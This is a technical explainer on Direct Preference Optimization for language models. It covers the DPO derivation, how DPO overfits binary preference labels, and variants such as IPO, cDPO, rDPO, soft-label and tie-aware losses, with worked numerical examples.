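# Limits of Direct Preference Optimization: overfitting to binary preference labels and balancing several objectives

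## How DPO learns from pairs of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and DPO adjusts those probabilities using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, the one someone preferred (the chosen answer) and the other (the rejected answer). Over many thousands of pairs, training makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. DPO measures how far the trained model has moved by comparing it with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

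Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated their DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with at most 57% for the reinforcement-learning method then in general use. DPO's convenience probably mattered more than its four-point lead. It needs no separate model to score answers and no reinforcement learning, and its core fits in a few lines of code.

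DPO took some months to catch on. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert recalls that people first had to find the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, which was trained with DPO, came out in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or a variant of it. Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert mentions the 2025 models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose makers applied it to reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer.

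### The older route

Before DPO, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

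Turning rankings into scores takes a theory of how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Give each answer a reward r. The probability that answer a beats answer b then depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it just over 99%. To train the reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) over all the pairs. All logarithms here are natural. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied the training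 data about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70%.

DPO, like the reward model, assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and this assumption can fail. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under the model, the scores in each pair differ by 1, so the scores of A and C must differ by 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time. If people pick A over C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though nobody's preferences are circular. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that a larger network does nothing to remove this kind of mismatch.

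In RLHF, the reward model is reliable only on text resembling the answers it learned from, and training for high scores can push the language model toward text where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty also preserves some variety, since without it training tends to put all the probability on one high-scoring answer.

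### From reward to loss in four steps

Rafailov and colleagues started from this same goal and found a way to reach it without the reward model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the reference model's probability. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

That is step one, and nothing in it is new. Step two is to solve it. Dividing by β, flipping the sign and collecting terms turns the problem into minimising the KL divergence between π and a reweighted version of the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the solution is that reweighted version:

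π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The effect of β is clear in a toy case where the reference model allows only two answers, equally likely, and one has a reward 1 point higher than the other. The optimal model gives the better answer with probability 73% when β = 1 and 99.995% when β = 0.1.

The formula is exact and, as it stands, useless, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could possibly write. In step three Rafailov and colleagues turned it round, solving for the reward instead of the model:

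r(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Step four puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both carry the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. With a for the chosen answer and b for the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss for a single pair:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − β · log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) )

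Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of the answer to the reference model's. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but the language model itself supplies the scores. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in this form. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the difference doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

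PPO subtracts the penalty explicitly during training, while DPO builds it into the derivation of its loss. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the model before it gets there.

### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters change the loss fastest. For one pair it is

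gradient = −β · σ( −margin ) · ( ∇ log π(a|x) − ∇ log π(b|x) )

Training steps against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is much higher than the chosen answer's, and close to 0 when it is much lower, so training gives more weight to pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder method without this weight could make the model degenerate. The factor β in front scales the whole step.

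At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training then moves the log-ratio to +5 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards at β = 0.1, the DPO paper's default, are 0.5 and −1.5, and the margin is 2. The loss falls to 0.127, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.119.

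| State of the pair (β = 0.1) | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Wrong order | −5 | +5 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Both down | −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

A log-ratio of +5 means that the whole answer has become about 148 times as probable as before. The log-ratio adds up small changes over every token (a word or piece of a word), so in a 200-token answer, each token becomes only about 2.5% more probable on average.

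The last two rows of the table have the same loss, even though the chosen answer in the bottom row has become 148 times less probable. The loss depends only on the margin, which can widen while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert reports that this happens in real training runs. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair.

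The usual account is that a large β keeps the model close to the reference model and a small one lets it move further away. The arithmetic supports this, since a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1, but a gap of only 4 when β is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a larger β as driving the model away from the reference more strongly. That is reasonable for the early steps, because the gradient is multiplied by β and so starts five times as large at 0.5 as at 0.1. But by the time the gap reaches 20, the gradient at β = 0.5 has almost vanished, while at 0.1 it still has about a quarter of its initial strength.

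### What the label leaves out

Each preference pair has a binary label that records which answer won, but not by how much, how certain the judgment was, or why. The loss therefore treats a pair in which one answer contains dangerous medical advice the same way as a pair in which one answer is slightly wordy, and uses the same β for both.

A label also doesn't show how many people would have agreed with it. At OpenAI, a single contractor judged most comparisons because of cost, and Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when they measured it. One judgement cannot distinguish a pair on which 95 people in 100 would prefer the winner from one on which 55 would. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) also criticizes DPO for assuming deterministic labels, although human preferences fluctuate with time and context. Wills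 and colleagues explain the problem mathematically. The margin that best fits a pair is the log of the odds that the chosen answer wins, which is about 2.2 if nine people in ten prefer it and infinite if everyone does. A pair with a single label looks unanimous, so the margin that best fits it is infinite.

The labels also omit the reasons for each preference, which matters because "better" often combines several standards. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when their contractors labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If a user had requested something harmful, the same two answers could get opposite labels under the two sets of priorities, and a reader couldn't tell from the label alone which set had been used.

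He and colleagues tried to restore some of this information. For each of the 59,960 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, they had three other language models estimate what kind of difference separated the answers, how large it was and how certain it was. They used the size and certainty to set a separate β for each pair, between 0.03 and 0.3. On a test that corrects for answer length, two of the four models they trained this way did better than with DPO using a single well-tuned β. The gain was modest, and the estimates came from AI models rather than from the people whose preferences were at stake.

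### Three meanings of overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. In writing about DPO, the word has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

One concern is that the trained model ignores the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind, raised this concern. According to the summary of their argument in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the reward model that DPO removes had restrained the trained model, which can converge on a single answer without it. When the labels are one-sided, β may then fail to keep the model close to the reference model. Measuring how far the model moves from the reference model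 at different settings of β would test for this.

Another sense of overfitting is *learning wrong labels*. Some labels are mistakes, and a method that fits every pair will fit those too. A variant called conservative DPO assumes that each label has some chance of being reversed. If that chance is 10%, the best margin for a pair is 2.2, however often the pair comes up in training. To test for this kind of overfitting, researchers can flip a known share of labels and measure how much worse the model gets.

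The remaining meaning is *losing quality while the training loss improves*, also called over-optimisation. Raheja and Pochhi describe how this typically happens in RLHF. As the model moves away from the reference model, the reward model's score keeps climbing, while quality as people would judge it rises and then falls. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline late in one of their own dialogue runs and asked whether it was over-optimisation, but did not answer the question. Because the training loss does not show the decline, detecting it requires measuring quality at intervals during training. Loss can also worsen while quality improves. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers, the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data, yet further passes still improved the ratings people gave.

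A model can overfit in one of these senses without overfitting in the others. For example, flipped labels can harm the model even when it stays close to the reference model.

### Online training and checkable answers

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, often from other models. Online methods such as PPO use answers sampled from the model as it trains, so the feedback applies to what the model would currently write. Periodically sampling new answers from the model, labelling them and training again makes DPO nearly online.

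Among online methods, DPO is now most often compared with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs an additional network, often as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead compares answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers (64 in the original experiments), each answer gets a reward, and training subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the good answer's score is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. *DeepSeekMath* kept the KL penalty but made it a separate term in the loss.

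Those rewards came from a reward model, but in mathematics and programming a short program can provide them instead, by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against tests. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains on mathematics with a rule-based check and omits the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, identifies DPO's main downside as its restriction to preference data, whereas methods of the PPO family accept any reward, including checkable ones. To use checkable answers in DPO, a developer first has to pair a solution that passed with one that failed.

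### The charges against DPO

Critics say DPO overfits its binary preference labels, though they do not always specify which of the three senses of overfitting they mean. They also say it weakens a model's reasoning, especially in mathematics, or at least improves it less than reinforcement learning on checkable answers does. They further object that DPO handles only one objective. It fits a single implicit reward to one label per pair, whereas developers want models that are helpful, truthful and harmless at once, and may want to choose how much of one quality to trade for another.

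## The case that the loss itself overfits binary labels

The most far-reaching criticism is that DPO's loss function itself causes overfitting, so better labelling instructions or a gentler training schedule would not fix it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that β no longer constrains the model when labels are one-sided. The model that minimises the loss then overfits by ignoring the reference model and giving the losing answer zero probability, however large β is.

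### An infinite target from one label

If everyone who compares answers A and B picks A, the Bradley-Terry model can match that record only with an infinite gap between the two answers' rewards. The optimal model's odds of writing A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(gap / β). An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so B's probability is zero whether β is 0.1 or 1,000.

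Real preferences are seldom unanimous, but many preference datasets have just one label per prompt, which always makes the preference look unanimous. Adding labels reduces this problem only slowly. If 80% of people prefer A, three people asked independently will all pick A 51% of the time, and five will all pick A 33% of the time.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability. If the labels matched the true 80% preference for A, DPO's optimal margin would be log 4, or about 1.39, and the optimal odds of A over B would be 4 to the power 1/β. A's probability would then be 0.80 at β = 1 and about 0.535 at β = 10, so a larger β would keep the model closer to the reference model, as intended. But if the only label comes from one person, the optimum gives the response that person preferred a probability of 1 at every β, even if that response is B.

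Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who write τ for β, traced the problem to the scale on which DPO and RLHF measure success. They defined a general objective:

average of Ψ( probability of beating an alternative answer ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. Setting Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ), the log-odds, gives the same optimal model as both RLHF and DPO when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. But the log-odds rise very steeply as q approaches 1. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite penalty can balance them.

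### Why a reward model may offer protection

In theory, RLHF should have the same problem, since its reward model learns from the same labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever some finite set of rewards fits the labels best, even if people's preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry. Every reward function has a matching optimal model, and the DPO loss of that model equals the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function. A model with a lower DPO loss than the RLHF solution would therefore correspond to a reward function that fits the labels better than the best one, which is a contradiction.

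They attributed the difference between RLHF and DPO to how developers train reward models. If the labels are all 0 or 1, a perfectly fitted reward model would produce infinite gaps between rewards. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which keeps the gaps finite and leaves the rewards underfitted, or less extreme than the labels imply. If the reward model stops at a gap of 2, RLHF's optimum in the two-answer example gives A a probability of 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 10. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

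This explanation is plausible, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test it and relied on practical experience and earlier work on reward models to support it. They also accepted that stopping DPO early can limit the damage.

### Identity Preference Optimization

The proposed remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q and so uses the win probability itself. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

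The derivation starts like DPO's. Write w(y) for the probability that answer y beats an alternative drawn at random from the pool of answers under comparison. The optimal model is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( w(y) / β ) / Z

Now compare two answers. Let h(a,b) be the log-ratio of a minus the log-ratio of b, where each log-ratio is log( π / π₀ ) as before. The normalising sum Z cancels, leaving

h(a,b) = ( w(a) − w(b) ) / β

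At this point DPO would bring in the Bradley-Terry model. IPO instead makes the equation into a squared error:

average of ( h(a,b) − ( w(a) − w(b) ) / β )²

This loss has a single minimum, provided the pool contains the same answers that the reference model can produce. A dataset does not contain the win rates w, only labels I, which are 1 if a beat b and 0 if it lost. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that replacing w(a) − w(b) with I changes the average loss only by a constant. The replacement is wrong for any individual pair, but the errors cancel on average because both answers come from the same pool and h is a term for a minus a term for b.

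Each recorded pair then enters the loss twice. In the order chosen–rejected, the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/β. In the reverse order, the label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squares and dropping a constant gives the IPO loss for a pair:

loss = ( h(chosen, rejected) − 1 / (2β) )²

The margin is β times the log-ratio gap h, so IPO's target margin is 0.5 at every β. If the margin overshoots this target, the loss rises and training narrows the gap again. DPO has no such stopping point. At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, while DPO is still widening the gap at 20.

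The table gives the optimal probability of A in the two-answer example.

| Labels | Loss | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, with A winning 80% | DPO | 0.999999 | 0.800 | 0.535 |
| One, won by A | DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Many, with A winning 80% | IPO | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| One, won by A | IPO | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

With one observed win for A, IPO gives A a probability of σ(0.5 / β), which falls smoothly from near-certainty to an even split as β grows. IPO still overfits to the single label, but the error is small: at β = 1 it gives A 0.622, when full knowledge of people's preferences would justify 0.574. The table also shows that the same β has different effects in the two methods. At β = 1, IPO stays much closer to the reference model than DPO does, even when the labels are accurate, so a fair comparison has to tune β separately for each.

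Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) later showed that IPO is equivalent to Nash Mirror Descent, a game-theoretic method for finding a model whose answers no rival model can beat on average. They combined the two in a variant called IPO-MD.

### Tests with three and four answers

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument on toy problems with no prompt and only three or four possible answers. In the three-answer tests, the model was just three adjustable numbers converted into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with each loss at several values of β, and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

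In the first dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO put all the probability on A at every β, while IPO's result depended on β. If the reference model is uniform, then at β = 1 the IPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At β = 0.1, those probabilities are 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001.

Another test concerned an answer that never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues considered this case less disruptive but much more common in practice, since a small dataset covers few of the possible answers and many of those appear only once. They reported that DPO drove the answer's probability to zero at every β, while IPO did not. The dataset they printed cannot produce this result. It contains two comparisons, A beating B and B beating A, and the third answer, C, never appears. Both losses would keep A and B level, and neither would push C's probability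 up or down. The same two comparisons appear in their November 2023 version, so the mistake predates the conference paper. They say they left out the pair A and C, which suggests that one of the comparisons was really between B and C. Their claim holds without the experiment, because lowering the probability of an answer that has only lost always lowers DPO's loss.

In the four-answer test, the fourth answer beats each of the others 75% of the time. The other three form a cycle: the first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth answer and DPO chose the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attributed DPO's choice to the 99% win rate, which is very large in log-odds.

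The printed percentages do not support that explanation. If every pair comes up equally often, DPO's loss ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth answer and about 50% for the first. Averaging log-odds also puts the fourth ahead, by 1.10 to 0.80. DPO might choose the first answer if that answer's win over the second came up far more often than the other comparisons. It is also odd that DPO reportedly failed to stay near the reference model as β grew. None of the percentages is 0 or 100, so the best-fitting rewards are finite and a large β should keep the model near the reference.

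Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left training a language model to future work, but they called their small experiments "sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited to learn from sampled preferences". The argument about the optimum is a proof, so it does not depend on the experiments. Whether it matters for language models depends on how close training gets to that optimum, and experiments on a model with three parameters cannot show this.

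### Training that stops short

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) confirmed and extended the argument in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that with one label per prompt, the optimum does not depend on the reference model at any β, both for DPO and for a family of variants that replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance. IPO's optimum still depends on the reference model.

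But they also noted that models trained with DPO do stay closer to the reference model as β rises. They attribute this to the fact that nobody trains to the optimum. Developers stop after a pass or two through the data, penalise large parameters (weight decay) and use networks of limited size. DPO's gradient also slows the approach to the optimum. At a margin of 5, a pair's weight has fallen to 0.7%, so the margin grows more and more slowly. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, likewise analyse a limited number of training steps instead of assuming convergence.

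This defence of DPO conflicts with the derivation that links DPO to RLHF, which assumes that training reaches the optimum without any such constraint. Hu and colleagues proved that the two methods can have different solutions once a constraint applies. In a simulation, they gave DPO and RLHF the same weight-decay penalty. The two solutions almost coincided without the penalty and moved further apart as it grew. So anyone who relies on early stopping to keep DPO near the reference model can't also assume that DPO finds the model RLHF would have found.

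IPO also has limits. Hu and colleagues considered a reference model that matches people's preferences on some prompts and does badly on others. Under fairly mild assumptions, they proved that if DPO or IPO improves the model on the prompts where it does badly, it must make the model worse on the prompts where it does well, because both methods use the same β for every prompt. They also repeated the three-answer test with true preferences corresponding to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 0.00001, DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the top answer.

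### A reward the model cannot express

DPO can also go wrong even with unlimited labels in exactly the right proportions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examined the step in DPO's derivation that converts any reward function into a matching model. That step requires a model that can assign any probability to any answer to any prompt. Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-answer pairs, so most reward functions have no exact match.

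Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO then settles on the closest reward function the network can express. Which function is closest depends on the dataset, because pairs that appear more often count for more. Statisticians call this kind of estimator misspecified.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and no setting of θ raises both relative to the third.

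Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The first is better by 1, so DPO fits a margin of 1 by setting θ = 1/β. At β = 10, that raises the first answer's probability from 0.333 to 0.367 and lowers the best answer's to 0.301. Training therefore lowers the average reward to 0.968. If most comparisons are between the first and second answers instead, DPO sets θ to −0.05 and the average reward rises to 1.017. RLHF with correct rewards also sets θ to about −0.05, whichever pairs are most common in the dataset.

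The problem in this example is not overfitting in any of the three senses, because the data contain no noise, no label looks more certain than it is, and DPO reaches its optimum exactly. Recording how strongly people preferred each answer would not help. The example is also consistent with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, because that proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution.

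Gopalan and colleagues proposed a fix called AuxDPO, which gives every answer in the training data an adjustable offset δ:

loss = −log σ( margin + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected) ) + λ · penalty

The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot express. The penalty allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's first small step away from the reference model. In the example, these offsets are equal for the first two answers and zero for the third. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into an offset of (1.5, 1.5, 0) and a remainder of (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The model can express the remainder by setting θ = −0.5/β, which is RLHF's solution.

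Experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The gap was smaller after training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, with 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. AuxDPO's advantage was significant when only a small part of the network was trained, the case in which the theory predicts the most trouble for DPO.

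These results fit the theory but do not rule out other explanations. Each offset belongs to one training answer, so it may also compensate for a mistaken label, which would help for a different reason. The proofs apply only when β is large enough to keep the model very close to its starting point, whereas DPO's usual β is 0.1.

### Label smoothing

If the trouble comes from labels that look certain, one remedy is to treat them as less certain. Conservative DPO (cDPO) does so with a standard technique called label smoothing. Write ε for the assumed chance that a label is reversed, and L(a,b) for the ordinary DPO loss when a is the chosen answer:

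cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L(a,b) + ε · L(b,a)

The best margin is now log( (1 − ε) / ε ). Because this is finite, β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. With ε = 0.1 and one observed win, the optimum in the two-answer example gives A a probability of 0.90 at β = 1 and 0.555 at β = 10. Avoiding the infinite target therefore doesn't require IPO's new objective.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, objected that cDPO is biased. If labels really do flip at rate ε, the average cDPO loss differs from the loss that clean labels would have given. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed term where cDPO adds it:

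rDPO loss = ( (1 − ε) · L(a,b) − ε · L(b,a) ) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the clean loss. For log-linear models with good coverage of the possible answers, they proved a bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels and grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Flipping 10% of labels raises the bound by a quarter, and flipping 40% multiplies it by five. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO got worse at high noise levels, and rDPO held up better than DPO and cDPO.

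Yet rDPO makes the infinite target worse. The table shows how hard each loss pushes apart the two answers in a single pair, with a negative number meaning that training pulls them back together.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | rDPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 |

As a pair's margin grows, DPO's push to widen it fades to almost nothing and cDPO's reverses, but rDPO's never falls below 0.125. rDPO's correction cancels errors across many pairs that share features, but it does not limit the margin of a pair that has only one label. So rDPO addresses the problem of learning wrong labels, while cDPO also addresses the problem of ignoring the reference model.

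Both methods need a value for ε, which developers seldom know. The proofs for rDPO assume that the true value is known, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggested choosing it by testing several values on held-out data. *ROPO* (2024) argues that in most cases cDPO and rDPO are not noise-tolerant, meaning that noisy labels lead to a different optimum than clean ones, and gives a counterexample for cDPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches rDPO as a remedy for overfitting to noise and puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors would correspond to an error rate of about 16% if every disagreement were a mistake.

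### Soft labels

Smoothing applies the same doubt to every pair. A soft label records the share of people who preferred the chosen answer, written p, separately for each pair. One way to use it is to put 1 − p in place of ε in the cDPO loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes multiplying the margin instead:

loss = −log σ( (2p − 1) · margin )

The multiplication removes the training effect of a pair on which people split evenly and keeps nearly the full effect of a pair with 95% agreement. It also works for IPO.

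The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. A larger one, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels and also judged the results, so no human preferences were involved at either stage. One task was to write plans for everyday activities such as going to see a film. The judge preferred the geometric method's plans to PaLM 2-L's own 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for DPO and 76.0% for cDPO with soft labels. After the removal of pairs with 80% agreement or more, the figures were 86.9%, 84.8% and 68.6%. (IPO did better than DPO on dialogue in the same study and far worse on planning.)

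cDPO's poor results count against the view that infinite targets are what harms DPO. Its targets are finite and match the recorded preferences. The model trained with it was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer, but it wrote the worst plans. The geometric loss, by contrast, keeps an infinite target for every pair whose preferences aren't evenly split, and only slows the approach to it.

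*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing text. A model that reproduces preferences accurately may still give its highest probability to a mediocre answer that was common in the training data, and it will write that answer if it always picks the most probable one. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, cDPO had this problem, while DPO and the geometric method moved probability towards the better answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues were concerned with distance from the reference model, but these results suggest that moving away from it can sometimes improve the output.

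### Ties and graded preferences

DPO has no way to record that two answers are equally good. Developers usually discard such pairs, as Meta did with similar answers when it trained Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, kept them by replacing Bradley-Terry with two models from the 1960s and 1970s that allow for ties. In the Rao-Kupper version, the losses are

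win: −log σ( margin − α )

tie: −log σ( margin − α ) − log σ( −margin − α ), plus a constant

They set α to log 3, which makes two equally good answers tie half the time. The loss for a tie is lowest at a margin of zero, so training on tied pairs pushes the model toward the reference model's odds between the two answers. The loss for a win still falls however large the margin gets. The other version, named after the statistician Roger Davidson, works much the same way.

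Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the model closer to the reference model but made its translations worse. With either of the new losses, the model performed about as well as one trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and its KL divergence from the reference model was lower. They found the same pattern in summarisation.

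Their measurements also test the original argument on a real language model. On held-out tied translations, ordinary DPO's average margin was close to zero, but individual margins had a standard deviation of 13.2 at β = 0.1. The model was nearly certain about pairs that were ties by construction. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3.

The same measurements show that β still constrained the model. On clear pairs, DPO's average margin was 8.2 at β = 0.1 and 10.0 at β = 1. Dividing by β gives log-ratio gaps of 82 and 10, so the model stayed much closer to the reference model at the larger β. DPO was badly overconfident in this experiment, but β still had an effect, whereas it would have none at the optimum.

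Other methods account for how strong each preference is. ODPO, another variant from 2024, does this by subtracting an offset from the margin. Chen and colleagues point out that with a fixed offset this is the same as the Rao-Kupper loss for wins, so the target is again infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model so that the margin between two answers' implicit rewards matches the difference between their scores from a reward model. If the scores differ by 1.4, the target margin is 1.4. This method did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, but it requires the separate reward model that DPO had made unnecessary.

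## The case that the data and the training schedule are at fault

The rival explanation is that DPO's loss works as designed, and the trouble comes from the preference pairs and how long developers train on them. Real training runs stop well short of the loss's optimum, so the infinite margin there would matter less than which answers the dataset covers, whether the model can learn from its pairs and labels, and how far the training schedule lets margins grow.

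### Answers missing from the data

DPO computes its loss only on the answers in the dataset, but a language model can write almost any text. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if a model minimises the DPO loss, so does any model that multiplies the probabilities of all the dataset's answers to a prompt by the same factor and divides the remaining probability among the other answers in any way.

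Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. The dataset compares only A and B, with plenty of accurate labels, and A wins 80% of the time. At β = 1, the loss is lowest whenever A is four times as probable as B, so these two models are equally good by DPO's measure:

| Model | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
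|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Far from the reference | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.16 |

The model in the bottom row nearly always writes C, an answer nobody has judged. RLHF would penalize this, because its penalty covers everything the model might write. IPO, like DPO, does not. The example involves no wrong labels or infinite targets.

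Kim and colleagues also worked out that a single training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more often in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The size of the change depends on that difference and on how often the answer appears in the data. If an answer never appears, the step doesn't directly change its probability, however good the answer is.

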